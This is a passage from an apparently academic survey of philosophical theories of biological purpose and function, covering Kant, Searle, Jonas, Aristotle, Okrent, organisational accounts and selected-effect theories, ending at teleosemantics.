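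This analogy is a guide for research. Anatomists assume that nothing in an animal is in vain, and Kant thinks they could no more give this up than physicists could give up the assumption that nothing happens by chance. He calls this kind of assumption regulative, because it directs inquiry without describing the object. Kant accepts that human beings can make sense of a tree only by thinking of an intention, but he takes this as a claim about human beings and does not accept that only an intention could have produced the tree. We never observe intentions in nature, he says, but add them in thought, and we have no right to assume that every thinking being would need to do the same.

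Kant says it is absurd to hope for another Newton who will explain a blade of grass by laws that no intention has arranged. But he thinks it would be presumptuous to claim that nature contains no such explanation, since we could not know that either. He also does not extend the analogy to everything useful. Pines grow well in the sandy soil that an ancient sea left, but we can understand the sand without supposing that the sea left it for the pines.

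Kant's claim that we need the analogy with intention holds up less well than his description of the tree. Ernst Haeckel, the German zoologist, thought Darwin was the Newton of the grass blade. He was only partly right, because natural selection works on things that already grow and reproduce, and those are the abilities Kant found puzzling. Biochemists have since explained a good deal of growth and reproduction without mentioning intentions. A Kantian can still say that we need the analogy to identify what has to be explained. A chemist could list every reaction in a leaf, but to call some of them nourishment and others damage, she has to think of the leaf as contributing to the life of the tree. It is not obvious that she also has to think of an intention.

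### Products or agents

Kant's readers disagree about whether he is comparing organisms to the things people make, such as houses and watches, or to people themselves, as beings who act for a purpose.

Kant's text offers support both for reading the analogy as one between organisms and the products of agency and for reading it as one between organisms and agency itself. In section 75, he says that we cannot think of organisms as organised without also thinking of them as intentionally produced, which suggests a comparison with products. But in section 65 he complains that the comparison with art places the artist outside the organism, and his own formula mentions our causality, not the things we cause. Angela Breitenbach defends the second reading. On her account, we understand an organism by likening it to our own activity of reason, in which we set ends and organise what we do around them,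 so we do not have to imagine a maker.

Hannah Ginsborg keeps part of each reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues in a 2004 paper that mechanism alone cannot explain either organisms or complex artefacts. For Kant, organisms differ from artefacts because they regenerate and reproduce, which leads us to find a natural purposiveness in them that artefacts lack. In other work, Ginsborg says she thinks that to regard something as purposive is to regard it as subject to a standard for how it ought to be, and that we can do this without supposing that anyone intended it to be that way.

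Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, also finds two ideas of purposiveness in Kant: an appearance of design, which organisms share with artefacts, and an appearance of agency, which only living things have. *Kant on Vital Forces and The Analogy with Life* proposes that the comparison with life is central to Kant's idea of a natural end. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Kant's objections to both ways of spelling out the comparison, although he says it may come closer than the comparison with art.

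The choice between these readings determines how far Kant puts intentions first. If he compares organisms to products, then thinking of a heart as being for something means thinking of somebody who meant it to pump. Intentions then come first both in the general idea of an end and in every thought about a particular organ. If he compares organisms to agents, we still get the idea of an end from our own case, but we apply it to the tree itself, without thinking of a maker. The tree and the person who studies it are then living things with something in common, and Kant's argument leaves open which of them had it first. Intentions matter least on Ginsborg's account, because we need only think that the heart ought to work in a certain way. Only beings who can think about standards can have that thought, but it need not involve anyone's plan.

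Nahas's division fits the text best, since Kant uses both comparisons, but it doesn't remove the tension between them. On all these readings, the priority Kant gives to minds is conceptual or epistemic. He does not claim to know that hearts have purposes at all, so he does not say that anyone's intentions give them purposes.

### Organisms as if designed

Later philosophers who liked Kant's caution often kept only the comparison with artefacts. Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, wrote in 1981 that teleology in modern biology is analogical: organisms seem designed, so biologists treat them as if they were. Nahas quotes his conclusion, "The artifact model is the key to biological teleology", but rejects it because Nahas thinks artefacts get their functions from the goals of agents. Ruse attributes the appearance of design to natural selection. A biologist can ask why an engineer would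 give a stick insect a twig-shaped body, guess that it hides the insect from birds, and test that guess.

If the analogy is only a way of finding hypotheses, statements about functions seem never to be quite true. Mohan Matthen argued against this in *Teleology and the Product Analogy* (1997). He agrees that attributing a function to a part of an organism likens it to a manufactured product. But he holds that the comparison is based on facts about the organism, so a function statement can be objectively true or false. Similarly, calling Italy a boot compares it to something people wear, but the shape of Italy's coastline makes the comparison right, and it would be wrong about Spain.

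Matthen's analogy, like Woodfield's, makes intentions only conceptually prior, because the facts about the organism that make the comparison a good one may have nothing to do with minds.

*Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) distinguishes two likenesses that the artefact analogy conflates. A heart resembles a pump because both move fluid. Body parts also resemble machine parts in a deeper way, because an engineer chooses each part as a means to what the machine is meant to do, and biologists make sense of organs as if somebody had reasoned about them in the same way. The analogy therefore leads back to an agent, since we understand a machine through its builder's reasoning. The paper concludes that such analogies are useful because they present nature in human terms, and strictly false for the same reason. This goes further than Kant, who thought we are no more entitled to deny an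 intention behind organisms than to assert one.

The analogy can also mislead. Engineers like to build machines from separate units so that they can work on one without thinking about the rest, and *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* warns against assuming that nature is built that way. The analogy also suits functions much better than goals. A heart is quite like a pump, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar is not much like a kettle, because nobody is using the bacterium for anything. If anything, it is more like the woman who gets up to fill the kettle. Someone who wants to explain all biological purposes by analogy will need agents as well as artefacts.

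### Searle's thumping heart

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, asks how there can be money, marriages and governments in a world of physical particles. He starts by separating intrinsic features, which a thing has whatever anybody thinks, from observer-relative features, which it has only relative to people who use it or regard it in a certain way. A screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, but its being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because it is one only because people made it to drive screws or use it for that. Whether it is a screwdriver is still not a matter of opinion, since anyone who says it is a spoon is wrong.

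Searle thinks that all functions are observer-relative, including the heart's. The heart pumps blood, and the animal's survival depends on it. Both are intrinsic facts, which Harvey and his successors discovered. When people add that pumping is the heart's *function*, Searle says, they are judging these facts by the value of survival, which biologists take so much for granted that they don't notice it. If people thought that the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better hearts. If people valued death above all else, cancer's function would be to bring it sooner.

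Hearts still differ from screwdrivers on this view. A screwdriver has its function because people put it to practical use, and somebody has to understand what it is for. Hearts go on working when nobody is paying attention, and we assign them functions as part of a theory of how animals live. But the only facts in nature are causal ones. In a world with plants and no minds, roots would take up water and this would keep the plants alive, but taking up water would not be what the roots were for.

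Searle does not think mental states are observer-relative in the way functions are. Whether something is a screwdriver depends on what people think, but whether they have that thought does not depend on an observer. The woman wants tea whether or not anyone regards her as wanting it. If wanting were observer-relative too, she could want tea only if a second mind regarded her as wanting it, and that mind would need a third to regard it as doing so. Searle holds that intentionality arrived with consciousness, which evolved in animals with nervous systems, and that any unconscious belief or desire must be one that could become conscious. In his view, organisms gave rise to minds, and all purposes depend on those minds. This makes intentions metaphysically prior to functions, although brains existed and hearts beat before anyone had intentions.

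#### Whether values explain malfunction

Searle offers malfunction as evidence for his view. We speak of better and worse hearts, but not of better and worse stones, unless we have given a stone a use, such as holding down papers. He thinks that causes alone cannot account for this, because a heart that fails to pump still behaves according to the laws of nature. It fails only in that it does not do what it is *supposed* to do, and Searle argues that this standard comes from our values.

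Searle makes this point against philosophers who define functions by their history, such as Wright and Millikan. On their view, he argues, colds would have the function of spreading cold germs, since there would be no colds if they didn't spread them. The example is less damaging than it looks, because a virologist might well say that sneezing serves to spread the virus. Sneezing would then have this function for the virus, though not for the patient.

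Values alone do not explain malfunction either. A heart with a hole in its septum pumps too little blood, and the patient's liver pumps none. We value her survival equally in both cases, but only the heart is malfunctioning. To explain the difference, Searle has to say that hearts normally pump blood, or that earlier hearts did, and these are facts about organisms. He can accept this and say that biological facts determine which part has which job, while our values determine that there is a job to be done. But then the observer contributes only the choice of survival as the standard, which is much less than the example of the thumping heart suggests.

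Searle also thinks the intensionality of function statements is a clue, perhaps a decisive one, that a mind is involved. A statement is intensional if replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can make it false. Rowing consists in pressing on water from a fixed point, but the function of an oar is to row with, not to press on water from a fixed point. Yet explanations that have nothing to do with minds can be intensional too. If a fuse blew because of a surge in the current, and the surge was the most expensive event of the week, it is still false that the fuse blew because of the most expensive event of the week. Function statements may be intensional just because they help to explain things.

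#### Whether survival is good for the organism

A natural objection to Searle is that survival is good for an organism regardless of who observes it. A man who puts down poison that stops rats' blood from clotting values their deaths, not their survival. Yet he does not conclude that the function of their blood is to leak. He chose the poison because he knows that clotting is there to stop a rat from bleeding to death, and his own values do not change that function.

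Searle could answer that the man is borrowing a standard he doesn't share. Searle allows that a function can serve a purpose the speaker doesn't have, as when a critic says that money serves to keep the powerful in power. But this answer makes it harder to say that the function depends on an observer's values, since nobody present has to value the rat's life and the borrowed standard seems to be the rat's own.

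Searle has a more general argument against this, modeled on one by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore pointed out that however we define "good" in natural terms, it remains an open question whether the things that fit the definition are good. Searle similarly asks what is so functional about functions, once somebody has defined them. If "good for the rat" means only that clotting keeps the rat alive, it describes a cause like any other. If it means more, it brings in a value, and values belong to those who hold them. Either way, the rat's blood itself has no purpose.

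Arguments like Moore's show that two concepts differ more reliably than they show that two things differ, and Millikan's comparison with water and H₂O applies here too. The function of clotting could consist in some natural fact about rats even though nobody can discover this by thinking about the word "function". But Searle is right that anyone who believes this must say which fact it is, and why that fact makes survival the standard for a rat when rusting away is not a failure for an iron bar.

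Searle's treatment of minds raises the same difficulty. A woman's desire for tea is satisfied if she gets tea and frustrated if she does not. Searle counts this as intrinsic, although he thinks the desire is a biological feature of her brain. So he already accepts that one natural state has its own standard of success, independent of any observer. He thinks consciousness makes this possible, but unless he can show that consciousness is necessary, he has no general reason to deny that a living body might have such a standard too.

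### Only life can recognise life

Searle remarks that if God looked at the world from outside, he would see no screwdrivers or bathtubs, only people treating certain objects as screwdrivers and bathtubs. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas uses a similar thought experiment to argue against the idea that purposes are missing from nature. He imagines a God who is a pure mathematician and asks how this God would understand a living organism.

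An organism constantly takes in food and gives off waste, and in the end little of its original material may be left. Jonas says that to a mathematician it would look something like a wave, a pattern that moves through one set of particles after another. The mathematician could describe every particle correctly and still miss that the organism keeps itself going and has something to lose if it stops. Jonas also says that only life can know life, meaning that we notice this because we are living bodies ourselves and know from our own experience what it is to need things.

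A follower of Kant could accept much of this as an account of how we think. Even if we need experience of our own bodies to see a bacterium as trying to stay alive, it doesn't follow that the bacterium is trying to do anything. People who have felt anger also see it in thunderstorms. Searle would add that we feel our needs as hunger and thirst, and nobody has shown that bacteria feel either.

Jonas's answer depends on evolution. He argues that if human beings descend from simpler organisms, it is arbitrary to suppose that concern for one's own existence began with us, since every organism must keep renewing itself or die. Descent alone does not establish this, because evolution also produces new things, such as feathers and language. Jonas also needs his claim about metabolism, that a thing which must keep working to exist thereby has a stake in whether it succeeds. If he is right, our own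 case comes first only in how we know about purposes. We recognise purposes in other creatures through our own, but we have purposes because we are organisms.

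## Living bodies as the first bearers of goals

Jonas thought that a bacterium has a stake in staying alive, although it has no idea of staying alive. Defenders of the organism-first view, who think purposes begin with creatures like this, have to explain what could give an organism a goal that no mind has in view. Aristotle faced a similar demand from people who thought nature had no purposes because they never saw it deliberate.

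### Aristotle on skill and deliberation

In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle begins by separating things that exist by nature from things that do not. An animal or a plant has a source of movement and rest within itself, while a bed, as a bed, has none. A dropped bed falls because it is made of wood.

In chapter 8, Aristotle argues that natural things also come about for ends. He says that things happen either by coincidence or for an end, and that what happens always or nearly always is not a coincidence. People don't put frequent rain in winter down to chance, though they would if it came in summer. Teeth grow in the same way in nearly every animal, so he concludes that they must grow that way for an end.

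Aristotle's argument from regularity fails, because many things happen regularly without being for anything. Iron rusts whenever the air is damp enough. Winter rain is regular too, so by his reasoning it ought to have a purpose, and some of his modern readers think he accepted this.

Aristotle's reply about deliberation is better. "Art does not deliberate," he writes, and by art he means a skill such as shipbuilding or medicine. A practised carpenter doesn't work out how to hold a plane, but she still planes the board for a purpose. If the shipbuilder's skill were in the wood, he adds, the wood would turn into ships by nature. He says nature is most like a doctor who treats himself, since the source of the change and the thing that changes are the same.

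The reply shows that a lack of deliberation is no evidence against a purpose, but not that trees have purposes. The carpenter wants a smooth board and knows how to get one, and the doctor wants to recover. Ducasse holds that a purposive act requires a belief and a desire, not deliberation, so he could agree with everything Aristotle says about skill and still find no purpose in an acorn. Aristotle's followers need to say what an acorn has in place of a desire.

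### Okrent's theory of goals

Mark Okrent proposes an answer in *Rational Animals* (2007) and develops it in *Nature and Normativity* (2018). He starts from the goals of whole organisms, whereas most philosophers who explain minds biologically start from the functions of parts. He thinks that behaviour can have a goal without any mental state, and that mental states get their content from the goals of the behaviour they help to explain. As a review of the earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, this reverses the common assumption that behaviour has a goal because of the mental state that causes it.

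His theory begins with the claim that goals exist only as parts of systems. He compares them to numbers, since there could not be a 6 without a 5 before it and a 7 after it. A lion crouches to hide, hides to get close to a buffalo, gets close to kill it, and kills it to eat. If we saw only the crouch, we could not tell whether she was hunting or resting.

If every goal depends on other goals, the whole system needs a basis, and Okrent thinks that basis is the organism's life. A lion's body is a very unlikely arrangement of matter, and it lasts only because lions do things that maintain it, such as eating. The basic goal, which Okrent calls intrinsic, can include reproduction as well as survival, and it varies with the kind of organism.

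He then defines what it is for an organism to do one thing for the sake of another. An organism does B for the sake of G if:

1. it belongs to a kind of living thing that has a certain intrinsic goal;
2. organisms of that kind typically reach the intrinsic goal by first bringing about G;
3. they typically bring about G by doing something like B;
4. this organism does B because it is at that stage of its life process.

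Suppose B is crouching in the grass and G is staying hidden from the buffalo. Lions stay alive by eating, they catch food by staying hidden, and they stay hidden by crouching. This lion crouches because she has reached that stage of a hunt, so she crouches in order to hide. The definition doesn't mention a mental state, and it applies even if the buffalo gets away. The future meal doesn't have to cause anything, because the stage she has reached is a present condition of her body. Okrent has therefore found a way to connect an end with what happens now without requiring that the end be represented. The argument from ends that do not yet exist depends on the assumption that this is impossible. The definition applies only to living things, so no machine can satisfy it.

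### Success and survival

In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent adds that nothing can act for ends unless most of what it does over time achieves its immediate goal. Lions meet this requirement even though they often fail to catch their prey, because they nearly always succeed in crouching, stepping forward and swallowing. Okrent thinks this requirement underlies a better-known one in the philosophy of language, the principle of charity, that an interpreter must take most of a speaker's beliefs to be true.

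He uses the requirement to argue that there are no desires without natural ends. A desire by its nature helps to explain why a creature acts for one goal and not another, so only a creature that acts for goals can have desires. But a creature acts for goals only if it mostly gets what it needs to stay alive. So only creatures with natural ends have desires, and these creatures will mostly want what is good for them, though an individual desire can still be bad for the creature that has it.

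The premise about success is the one to doubt. Creatures that keep failing die, but this may only explain why we seldom meet them, just as the deaths of other soldiers explained why Ducasse's pious man saw only minor wounds. It doesn't show that the dead ones had no goals. A newly hatched turtle that a gull eats on the beach was surely on its way to the sea. Okrent can accept this, because his definition refers to how turtles in general live. A harder case for him would be a creature that was the only one of its kind and failed at everything for an hour before it died. He would have to deny that it ever tried to do anything. He could defend this by asking what would determine its goals, since it never reached any and there were no others of its kind.

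### Lions with reasons and wasps without them

A digger wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes back out to drag the cricket inside. In a much-repeated story, an experimenter moves the cricket a short way while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and she does this dozens of times if the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. By Okrent's definition she has a goal, since wasps of her kind feed their young this way. But we can explain each movement by where the cricket is and which part of the routine comes next, without mentioning how things seem to her. (The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the experiment, found that some wasps did stop checking, so real wasps may be less rigid than the one in the story.)

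The lion doesn't follow a fixed routine. She crouches when the buffalo is upwind, but if it is downwind and hasn't noticed her, she may circle round it. Whether it is north or south of her makes no difference. She responds to what helps or hinders a hunt. Okrent calls this an affordance, a term from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. Because she can be mistaken, we have to mention how things seem to her, which we didn't have to do with the wasp.

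In Okrent's view, only flexible behaviour of this kind calls for belief and desire. The content of her desire is the goal it explains, and the content of her belief is whatever must be true for her action to succeed. If crouching works only if the buffalo is upwind, then when she crouches she takes it to be upwind.

On this account, a belief or desire explains an act already described by its goal. A lion's beliefs and desires explain why she *hides*, not why her legs bend. Many philosophers of mind would start with the bending of her legs and hope to use her mental states to account for the goal. Okrent thinks her desires could not be about anything unless her behaviour already had a goal.

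The reviewer of *Rational Animals* asks what beliefs and desires are on this theory. Okrent says in some places that animals have them and in others that the concepts are useful for explaining what animals do. He also says that a mental state has its content because of its role in explaining and justifying action. But if only humans give such explanations, lions seem to have beliefs only because people are inclined to explain their behavior that way. The reviewer compares this with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. If Okrent's theory is similar, a lion's beliefs depend on how we explain her behavior, even though her goals are her own.

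Okrent could answer that a lion has a belief if an explanation of this kind *would* fit her, whether or not anybody gives it. There could then have been lions with beliefs before there were people. He would still have to say what makes the explanation fit, presumably that she behaves flexibly. The reviewer has doubts about this too. A tennis player's return is flexible, has a goal, and may be unlike any stroke she has played before, but she doesn't seem to make it by drawing conclusions about her situation or her opponent's mind. If skilled movement can be this flexible without belief, then Okrent's way of getting from goals to minds is incomplete. The doubt does not affect his claim that wasps and lions have goals.

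### How a heart helps to maintain itself

Okrent relies on the idea of a pattern that keeps itself going. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, examine this idea more closely and use it to explain the functions of parts. One of their examples is a candle flame, which vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen. Without these effects it would go out, so the flame helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. They call this circular dependence organisational closure.

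Mossio and colleagues think closure makes teleological explanation legitimate. If something exists partly because of what it does, its effects help explain why it is there. Closure also sets a standard for the system's behaviour, because the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. Its goals are the stable states in which it can go on existing, and no observer has to choose them.

They do not think that parts of a flame have functions, because everything in the flame contributes to a single overall pattern. A living cell makes different parts that do different things. Its membrane keeps the chemicals inside at suitable concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need replacing. A trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

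- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
- that organisation produces and maintains the trait;
- the system has distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. By pumping blood, it supplies the cells with nutrients, removes their waste, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body in turn grows the heart and keeps it alive, and it has many other organs that do other things. The heart's thumping doesn't help maintain the body, so it is not a function. A pacemaker meets the first condition because it keeps the patient alive, but it doesn't meet the second because her body neither made it nor repairs it. Its purpose comes from the engineers who designed it and the surgeon who put it in.

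In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) describe closure in terms of constraints. A constraint directs a process without being changed by it in the time the process takes, as the wall of an artery directs the blood during a heartbeat. In an organism, each constraint depends on others and helps to maintain others, while food and energy pass through from outside. Nahas explains how this separates intrinsic from extrinsic purpose. The body's purpose is intrinsic because we can trace the dependence in a full circle without leaving the body. To explain why a heart exists, we have to refer to the body, so the heart's purpose is extrinsic, although it doesn't come from a maker or user.

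On this account, a part can have a function without a history of natural selection. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini give the example of a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The trait already helps keep the bacterium alive, although selection has not yet favoured it.

The flame is a problem for both theories. Justin Garson, who reviewed *Nature and Normativity*, uses it as a counterexample to Okrent. Okrent distinguishes an organism from the solar system, which also maintains a pattern, because an organism responds to changing conditions in ways that tend to keep it alive. But a flame also changes when someone blows on it gently, and it keeps burning. Garson thinks there is clearly no right or wrong way for a flame to behave. Mossio and colleagues deny that the flame has functions, but by their own account it has closure, and therefore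 goals and a standard of behaviour.

They could accept this and say that a flame's goals are very simple. Bich has since emphasized regulation instead. An organism has parts that detect changes and alter how other parts work, as when a bacterium that runs out of one sugar starts making the enzymes to digest another. A flame has no such parts. Regulation can't be enough by itself, since Ducasse's water tank has a float that regulates the water level. But the bacterium makes its own regulating parts, while the tank doesn't build or repair its float. If an organism must both maintain itself and regulate how it does so, the theory can exclude flames and tanks without mentioning minds.

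### Sperm and goose calls

Some traits do nothing for the organism that has them. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* (2016), discuss sperm, which is essential to the next generation but doesn't keep the male alive. Adult greylag geese have calls that stop their young from trying to fly too early, which helps the goslings but not the parent. If a trait has a function only when it contributes to the organism that has it, neither sperm nor these calls have a function.

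Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) had already proposed a solution in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. They said that parent and offspring together form a larger system that maintains itself for longer than either of them lives. Sperm helps maintain this larger system, which also produces the sperm, so sperm has a function after all.

Artiga and Martínez argue that this solution turns the organisational account into a historical one. A gander's sperm has not yet produced any goslings and may never do so. His father's sperm helped to bring him into existence. So if we say that the gander's sperm exists because of what sperm does, we are citing the effects of earlier sperm. Etiological accounts already explain functions this way, by a trait's history. The organisational account would also lose its main advantage, that it derives functions from what the organism is doing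 now.

Mossio and Saborido answer in *Functions, organization and etiology* that the system they have in mind is not the lineage. They define closure as a network of mutual dependence described without regard to time. Geese depend on sperm and sperm depends on geese, and we can say this without specifying which goose produced which sperm. This keeps the two theories distinct, but it makes it harder for the organisational account to explain why a trait exists, which was one of its original aims. A particular gander's sperm exists because of particular events in a particular order. A description that leaves out time can explain what sperm does for geese in general, but not how this gander's sperm came to exist.

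Artiga and Martínez don't claim that purposes depend on minds, so their objection doesn't support the intentional-first view. If they are right, organisms can still have purposes without minds, but a body's present organisation is not enough to explain all of them.

### Walsh and Nahas on ways of life

The organisational account suits hearts better than it suits the lion's hunt. A trait that helps maintain the body that maintains it exists because of its effects, but a single crouch is over in a minute and does nothing to sustain itself. Nahas makes this criticism and prefers the ecological account of the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, which starts from observable behaviour. On his account, an organism has goals, a range of things it can do, and surroundings that offer it opportunities and obstacles. It is an agent if it uses what it can do to reach its goals as its surroundings change.

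On this account, an explanation by goals describes how the means depend on the goal, and is not a causal explanation. If the goal had been different, the organism would have done something else, and if one means had not been available, it would have tried another. Nahas illustrates this with a story from Aristotle about a man who goes to the market for some other reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. If he had left home a little later, he would have missed the debtor. If he had been looking for the debtor, leaving late would have mattered much less, because he would have kept looking. A bacterium is more like the man who is looking, because it would swim somewhere else if the sugar were there instead.

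Walsh rejects the assumption that explaining an event requires citing one of its causes. In his view, an end that doesn't exist yet can explain what a bacterium does without causing it. But Ducasse thought a dependable pattern was not enough for an explanation. A marble will also return to the bottom of a bowl from many starting points. Nahas accepts that the ecological account may not adequately specify which things are agents.

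To fill this gap, Nahas adds the idea of a way of life. An agent's many goals fit together into a kind of life, such as a heron's or a giraffe's. A marble in a bowl has only one place to return to, and nothing else it does fits together with that. Nahas compares living as a giraffe to health, rather than treating it as another goal alongside eating and drinking. The comparison follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who says that health is not strictly a goal for giraffes but the condition that enables them to go on living as giraffes.

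Ways of life are not completely fixed in advance. Nahas mentions a two-legged goat, which showed how many ways of living are possible for goats. The case is awkward for Okrent because a goat that hops on its hind legs to reach grass is not doing what goats typically do. He has to say either that hopping is similar enough to walking or that the goat is flexible enough to have its own reasons.

### Turning the artefact model round

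Ruse thought we should understand purposes in biology by comparing organisms with artefacts. Nahas argues that this reverses the order of explanation, because an artefact has a function only if some agent has a goal.

Nahas imagines two soldiers running across a field under fire. A helmet stops a bullet and saves one of them, and a Bible in the other's pocket does the same for him. The first soldier wears the helmet because he wants to stay alive, so its function is to protect him. The second carries the Bible for some other reason, so stopping bullets is not its function, even though it saves his life. The function depends on whether an agent's goal explains why the thing is there or why the agent uses it.

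It follows that a thing has a function only in relation to some activity. A rock has the function of a hammer while somebody drives nails with it, even though nobody designed it. A screwdriver is for opening paint cans while somebody is opening them with it. The designer's intention explains why the screwdriver exists, but it doesn't settle what the screwdriver is for. Nahas extends this to parts of the body. The black heron spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade, which attracts fish and makes them easier to see. Its wings are for making shade while it fishes and for flying while it is in the air.

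If this is right, we can't explain the goals of organisms by comparing organisms with artefacts, because we need agents with goals to explain artefacts. This is a good argument against Ruse, but it leaves much of the intentional-first view intact, because Ducasse and Woodfield start from an agent who wants something, not from artefacts. Woodfield defines an artefact's use by what somebody wanted and believed. Both could agree with Nahas that a helmet gets its purpose from a soldier.

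The two sides would disagree about which things are agents. The soldiers and the person hammering with a rock all know what they are trying to do, so a mentalist can say that their represented ends are enough to explain these cases. A heron probably also represents the fish as its goal. The argument would count against the intentional-first view only if it included agents that represent nothing, as may be true of a bacterium. But the two sides disagree about whether such agents exist, and the point about artefacts can't show that they do, so Nahas has to rely on the ecological account to show it.

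### Whether an observer chooses the end

Searle would say that all these theories rely on a value judgement. Biologists can discover that clotting keeps a rat alive, but somebody has to decide that staying alive matters. Okrent, and Mossio and colleagues, can at least say how a rat differs from an iron bar in a way that doesn't depend on anybody's values. The rat exists only as long as it keeps doing things, whereas the bar goes on existing even if it does nothing.

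Searle could accept the difference but deny that it gives the rat a purpose. The rat's blood must clot for the rat to go on living, but a fire also needs oxygen to go on burning, and we don't conclude that the fire ought to get some. Mossio and colleagues say that what a self-maintaining system does is relevant *to the system* because its existence depends on it. But the fire's existence also depends on what it does, so they still have to explain what more the rat has.

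Survival also seems to be the wrong end for some organisms. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn, and die soon afterwards. If every organism's end were to survive, the salmon would be making a mistake. Okrent avoids this problem by letting the intrinsic goal vary between kinds of organism. Dong and Piccinini count development, reproduction and helping others as biological goals, along with survival. But the longer the list gets, the more it can look as if observers are adding whatever goals they need.

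Observers can't attribute just any goal to an organism, however. The claim that salmon swim upriver to spawn correctly predicts how they will behave when conditions change. The claim that they do it to feed bears does not, even though they feed bears every year. A salmon that finds a fallen tree in its way will look for a way past it, but if the bears moved to another river, the salmon wouldn't follow them. Even an observer who cares only about bears will get the same result.

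This kind of test can rule out many ends without leaving exactly one. Garson gives the example of a mouse that defecates whenever it has eaten cheese. On the usual accounts of goals, if the mouse's behaviour is directed at eating the cheese, the same behaviour is also directed at defecating. Okrent's definition excludes some side effects. For example, eating cheese makes a mouse smell of cheese, but the smell doesn't help it stay alive. A mouse must get rid of waste to stay alive, however, so Garson's example is harder to exclude. Similarly, a salmon that spawns has offspring, continues its family line and passes on its genes, and it is hard to find a case that would show which of these it was aiming at.

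One possible answer, which Ernest Nagel came to accept, is that whether a system is directed at a goal depends on how people analyse it. Garson points out that Okrent can't give this answer, because the people doing the analysis have interests and purposes, which Okrent wants to explain by the goals of organisms. Okrent's argument would then be circular, like that of a mentalist who explains functions by mental states and mental states by functions.

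Okrent could instead accept that some goals are slightly indefinite. A woman who fills her kettle may want tea, a hot drink, or a few minutes away from her desk, and she may not be able to say which. Nobody concludes from this that she had no purpose until an observer chose one for her.

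## Natural selection as the source of purposes

Okrent and the defenders of the organisational account look for an organism's purposes in how it lives now, but many other naturalists look to its ancestors. Their theory fits the way biologists often explain a trait by one of its effects. A zoologist may say, for example, that zebras have stripes because stripes keep off biting flies, since tsetse flies seem to avoid landing on striped surfaces. Garson asks how an effect of having stripes could explain why zebras have them. As with heartbeats, the answer is that past instances can be causes, although future ones cannot. The stripes of earlier zebras kept flies off them, so those zebras left more young, which inherited the stripes.

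### What earlier hearts did

Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defended a definition built on this pattern. On her selected-effect account, the function of an organ is whatever earlier organs of its type did that met two conditions. It contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors, and it caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. (Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an animal's own success in reproducing plus the help it gives to relatives that share its genes.)

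Earlier hearts both pumped blood and thumped. Animals whose hearts pumped well lived long enough to have young, which spread the genes for such hearts. The thumping did not help them reproduce. So today's hearts are for pumping, not thumping, regardless of what anybody values. Sperm and goose calls, which were difficult for the organisational account, fit the selection account because both helped ancestors leave descendants.

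Millikan had given a more general definition in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Put roughly, a thing has what she calls a proper function, F, if one of these is true:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F.
2. Something else produced it, that producer had the function of doing F in its circumstances, and the producer normally does F by making things of this sort.

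A heart meets the first condition. The second gives what Millikan calls derived functions, which matter a good deal once the theory reaches the mind. Her definition also covers words, customs and tools. (Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s was broader still, since it asked only that a thing be there because of its effect.)

Millikan looks to a thing's history to determine its purpose mainly because things that don't work still have purposes. A can opener that will not open any can is still a can opener. The fact that most can openers work doesn't explain why the broken one counts as one of them. Resemblance doesn't explain it either, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. A diseased heart counts as a heart because it comes from the same line of copies as the healthy ones. Something can even have a purpose that it usually fails to fulfil. Sperm are for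 fertilising eggs, though nearly all of them die without doing so.

Theories that define functions by what a thing tends to do now usually add "in normal conditions", and Millikan asks which conditions those are. Her example is a mouse called Amos, who tends to run away from cats, but not underwater or without oxygen. If normal conditions are the ones that most mice are in, then throwing every mouse except Amos into outer space would make outer space normal for Amos, and there he would mainly tend to explode. If they are the conditions in which Amos would do best, they include a world without cats. She concludes that normal conditions are, at least roughly, those in which running away from cats helped earlier mice survive. Okrent's definition raises the same question, because it refers to what organisms of a kind typically do.

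However, a part's function can change as a species evolves. The ancestors of penguins, for example, flew with the limbs that are now flippers. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore base a part's function only on recent selection, which can continue after a trait has stopped changing because it still removes harmful mutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a worry that the account is circular. If a part's type depends on its function, and its function depends on the history of its type, it seems that neither can be determined before the other. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that biologists can trace the line of inheritance from ancient forelimbs to flippers without knowing what the limbs were for, and then divide the line wherever selection for some effect started or stopped.

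### What a desire is for and what a belief must match

Teleosemantics is the theory that mental states get their content from biological functions. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), introduces it with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau thinks a call's meaning depends on how hearers respond, not on what prompts the call. Even if nervous monkeys gave the eagle call mostly at clouds and aeroplanes, it would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up helps a monkey only when there is one.

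Callers and hearers can also be parts of the same animal. Suppose a system in the animal responds to an inner state R with behaviour B, and the function of that system is to bring about an end E. Then R represents whatever condition C has to hold for B to bring about E.

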